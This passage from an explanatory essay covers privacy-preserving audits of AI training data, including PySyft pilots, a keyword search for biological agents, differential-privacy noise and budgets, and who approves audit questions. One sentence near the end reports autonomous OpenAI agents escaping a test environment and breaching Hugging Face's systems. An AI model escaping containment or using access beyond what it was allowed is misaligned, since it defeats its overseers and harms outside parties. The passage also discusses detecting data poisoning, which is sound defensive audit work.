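The procedure resembles one that the US government uses for sensitive statistics. Researchers with special clearance enter a secure building without electronic devices, analyse the data there, and leave without their results. An employee reviews the work and later sends them the results. PySyft removes the need to travel. It also lets the auditor propose a new kind of question at any time, which the cryptographic system Arc does not allow.

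The simplest version of PySyft provides input privacy but neither kind of verification. The company could run the regulator's program on a cleaned copy of the messages, or enter a zero by hand. OpenMined acknowledges that the auditor has to trust the owner to offer genuine data, and proposes more elaborate setups with stronger checks. The owner also sees the answer before deciding whether to release it, and so can withhold an unfavorable one.

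### The Dailymotion pilot

In 2023 four outside researchers used PySyft to study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video platform. The pilot was a project of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies that formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a profile on the UK government's website, a New Zealand report found that online content helped radicalise the terrorist.

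The researchers asked whether Dailymotion's algorithms favoured suggestive videos. The company supplied 10 million recommendation records, with a score for each video that combined signs of violence and sexual content. Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main algorithm, which handled 77 per cent of traffic, promoted videos across the whole range of scores, while the other two handled only videos that scored below 0.5. The main algorithm also gave 75 per cent of its recommendations to the top 10 per cent of videos.

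These findings rest on Dailymotion's own scores, so they are only as accurate as the company's ratings of its videos. The records also could not show why two algorithms avoided suggestive content. Wagh and colleagues suggest that Dailymotion did this deliberately, to protect advertisers' brands or comply with regulations, but an auditor would have to ask the engineers to be sure.

Published accounts differ on how the pilot protected users. The UK government's profile says every result was differentially private. Wagh and colleagues say LinkedIn required differential privacy, while Dailymotion chose to review each question by hand. But they also describe one of the Dailymotion statistics as differentially private. An auditor who publishes results from such a system should state how much noise, if any, each number contains.

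### A trial on training data

Dailymotion's records showed what its algorithms did but not what data had trained them. In 2024 OpenMined tried the same procedure on training data held by EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a keyword search of more than 200,000 documents for three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. Most of the documents were ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute supplied a private set that mentioned the agents often.

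| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The search worked best for "subtilis", probably because the name has few variants. It flagged roughly 60 documents, which EleutherAI inspected before giving the evaluator a summary.

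The researchers could calculate these rates because they already knew which documents were relevant. An auditor of a truly private corpus would not know this, so a result of zero could mean that the data were clean or that the search was poor. EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure how well a search works before sending it to the owner. The trial also did not establish how an evaluator could confirm that the search had run on the promised data.

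As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a leading developer opening its training corpus to questions in this way.

Bluemke and colleagues propose several other uses of structured transparency in AI governance. Outside researchers could test a model without receiving a copy, and users could confirm that the model answering them is the one an auditor approved. Prototypes of both now exist. A company could also check a therapy app's replies without reading users' conversations. Several organisations could jointly control a model they had all paid for, and regulators could repeat their tests whenever a developer changed a model. Bluemke and colleagues warn that these systems need common standards, because an approval recorded in one system is of little use if the next system cannot read it.

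### One question, with numbers

Even a count can expose someone, for example if the regulator asks how many messages contain a particular patient's name and diagnosis. The program can prevent this by adding random noise to the count.

Laplace noise is a common choice. It is centred on zero, and values farther from zero are less likely. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the scale is 10 and the standard deviation is √2 × 10, or about 14.

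If 250 messages contain the suspicious phrase, the program might report 241 or 263, and if none do, it might report −8 or 12. The noise shifts the count by less than 30 in 95 per cent of cases. If the regulator treats any answer above 125 as a sign of poisoning, noise will lead to the wrong conclusion about twice in a million attempts. The answer does not identify any message, and one patient's message can change the probability of any particular answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1.

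The regulator may next want to know when the messages arrived. The program can report a noisy count for each month. All these counts together use only epsilon 0.1 of the privacy budget, because each message belongs to just one month. If most of the 250 arrived in the same month, that month will stand out.

#### Question budgets

Each further question about the same patients adds to the total epsilon. One hundred questions at epsilon 0.1 add up to a total of 10, which raises the limit on how much one message can change the probability of a set of answers from a factor of 1.1 to about 22,000. A more careful calculation lowers the total to about 6.3 if the parties accept a delta of one in a million. An auditor who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers would reduce the noise from 14 to 1.4, close to the contribution of a single patient.

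The regulator could instead ask 100 questions at epsilon 0.01 each, for a total epsilon of 1. But the noise in each answer would have a standard deviation of 141, and the regulator would reach the wrong verdict about 14 per cent of the time using the threshold of 125. It is therefore better to ask a few well-chosen questions.

Software can enforce a privacy budget. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that strictly limits the total epsilon of the results an analyst receives. For training data, all auditors should share one budget, because two auditors could pool their answers. The audited company might then invite friendly auditors to use up the budget on harmless questions, so the regulator should reserve part of it from the start.

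#### When one contributor sends all the poison

The noisy count works in this example because the attacker used 250 accounts. If one account had sent all 250 messages, the number of contributors with the phrase would be 1, and the noise would hide it. Counting messages instead would not help, because to protect a contributor who can send up to 250 messages, the program would need 250 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 3,500.

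A hospital network can avoid this problem if its guarantee covers each patient rather than each hospital, because a hospital that supplied hundreds of bad records would still stand out.

### When the auditor does not know what to ask

The regulator in the example already knew the phrase, but an auditor often knows only that a model behaves strangely and has to read some of the data to form a specific suspicion. In Egler and colleagues' experiments with auditing agents, the training data helped mainly because the agents learned from it what to ask.

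Hall and colleagues describe how computer security came to depend on "many eyes", outsiders who freely examine a system and report weaknesses its designers missed. They also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that openness helps only if people study the code. Under a system of agreed questions, fewer people examine the data, and auditors have to decide where to look before they have seen any of it.

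Broad statistics can help an auditor get started. In the 2023 pilot, one researcher first gathered general figures from both platforms so that the others could build on them. An auditor of a training corpus could similarly ask for its main sources, topics and most common phrases, and how these changed over time. But a few hundred poisoned documents will rarely show up in statistics about the most common content.

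Mock data can misrepresent the real data. At LinkedIn, the mock data were smaller and neater, with few extreme values, whereas the real data had many. Wagh and colleagues say this sometimes misled the researchers, who had to send further requests to learn what the real data looked like. This is a serious drawback when looking for poisoned records, because mock data that imitate typical records will probably leave out the unusual ones.

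Sometimes a person has to read the records. If the company let a regulator's inspector read 1,000 of the 200,000 messages, chosen at random, the sample would have a 71 per cent chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned messages. The inspector might still not recognise it, and 1,000 patients would lose some privacy. Removing names would help a little, but Trask and colleagues note that in some data, such as MRI scans, it is hard to remove personal information without damaging what researchers need.

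As a reasonable compromise, an inspector could read a small sample on the company's premises and use it to write questions for the whole corpus. The inspector might notice something unexpected, and most patients' messages would stay unread.

### What a dishonest owner can still do

A data owner can refuse an awkward question. Beers and Toner point out that owners could approve or deny every question in OpenMined's deployments up to 2025. They argue that companies can no longer use privacy as a conclusive excuse, and that the law should require them to cooperate with important research. They cite a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. That proposal would not cover a medical chatbot's training data, but some authorities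 in the EU will be able to demand the data behind high-risk systems.

An owner can also alter the data. It reads the auditor's program, so it knows what the auditor suspects and could delete the 250 messages before running the search. A commitment made before training would expose the deletion if the owner also had to prove that it trained on nothing else.

Beers and Toner report that OpenMined was developing a way for researchers to keep their programs secret from owners. This would hide what the auditor suspects, but someone other than the owner would then have to check that the program did not leak patients' messages.

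Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how an auditor could detect a developer reporting a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor chose. They trained small neural networks to audit 1,500 simple models. Access to the models' internal workings mattered most for catching this deception. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, the number of questions and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access.

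An auditor who cannot get deeper access may therefore be able to ask more questions instead, but this is a poor substitute if the owner might be lying. The experiments used models much simpler than a chatbot and did not involve questions about training data, so the same trade-offs may not apply to chatbots or to such questions.

Finally, an owner can use a narrow audit to look open. Hall and colleagues mention "openwashing", in which developers call their software open source without following the accepted principles. A company could similarly answer ten easy questions and then advertise that it had passed an outside audit.

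Even an investigation of a serious incident can be narrow. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only outside investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

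Such restrictions would be harder to impose if an independent party approved the questions. Publishing the full list of questions, including those the owner refused, would let readers judge how much the audit covered. If a question would itself reveal private information, the auditor could publish a general description of it instead.

### Who should approve the questions?

The owner knows the data best and has a duty to protect the patients, but it should not have the final say in an investigation of its own conduct. A regulator with sole control could ask for more than it needs, which is another instance of the recursive oversight problem.

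Bluemke and colleagues suggest sharing control among several parties, such as funders and groups that protect vulnerable people. Software can enforce this by running a program only after the required parties approve it. Under OpenMined's proposed joint arrangement for enclaves, every organisation that contributes data can veto a use of its own data. This protects contributors well, but a contributor that supplied poisoned data could block the search that would expose it.

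Suppose the approvers are the company, the regulator and a patients' group, and that each makes honest, independent mistakes 10 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Reasonable questions approved | Harmful questions approved |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 73% | 0.1% |
| Any two are enough | 97% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three to agree protects patients better, but a company with something to hide could stop the audit by refusing every question. A better rule would let any two approve a question but give the patients' group a veto over questions that could identify someone. The company could still object that a question threatens a trade secret, but the other two would decide whether a confidentiality agreement was enough.

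People outside this group may also have good questions. Some respondents to a consultation by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, argued that individuals and creators should be able to request access to AI datasets to look for personal data or copyrighted works. Individuals and creators could send their questions to the same approvers, but the approvers would have to prioritize them because the privacy budget is limited.

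The best time to agree on the rules is before training, when the contributors can still withhold their data. Bluemke and colleagues propose that groups of data owners bargain with developers, for example by supplying data only if the developer shares information about safety and accidents. A hospital network could similarly require the developer to let independent reviewers approve or refuse audit questions, with a deadline for each decision and a written reason for each refusal. The reviewers would need to see the proposed program, how much of the privacy budget it would use and how much remains, but not the patients' records.
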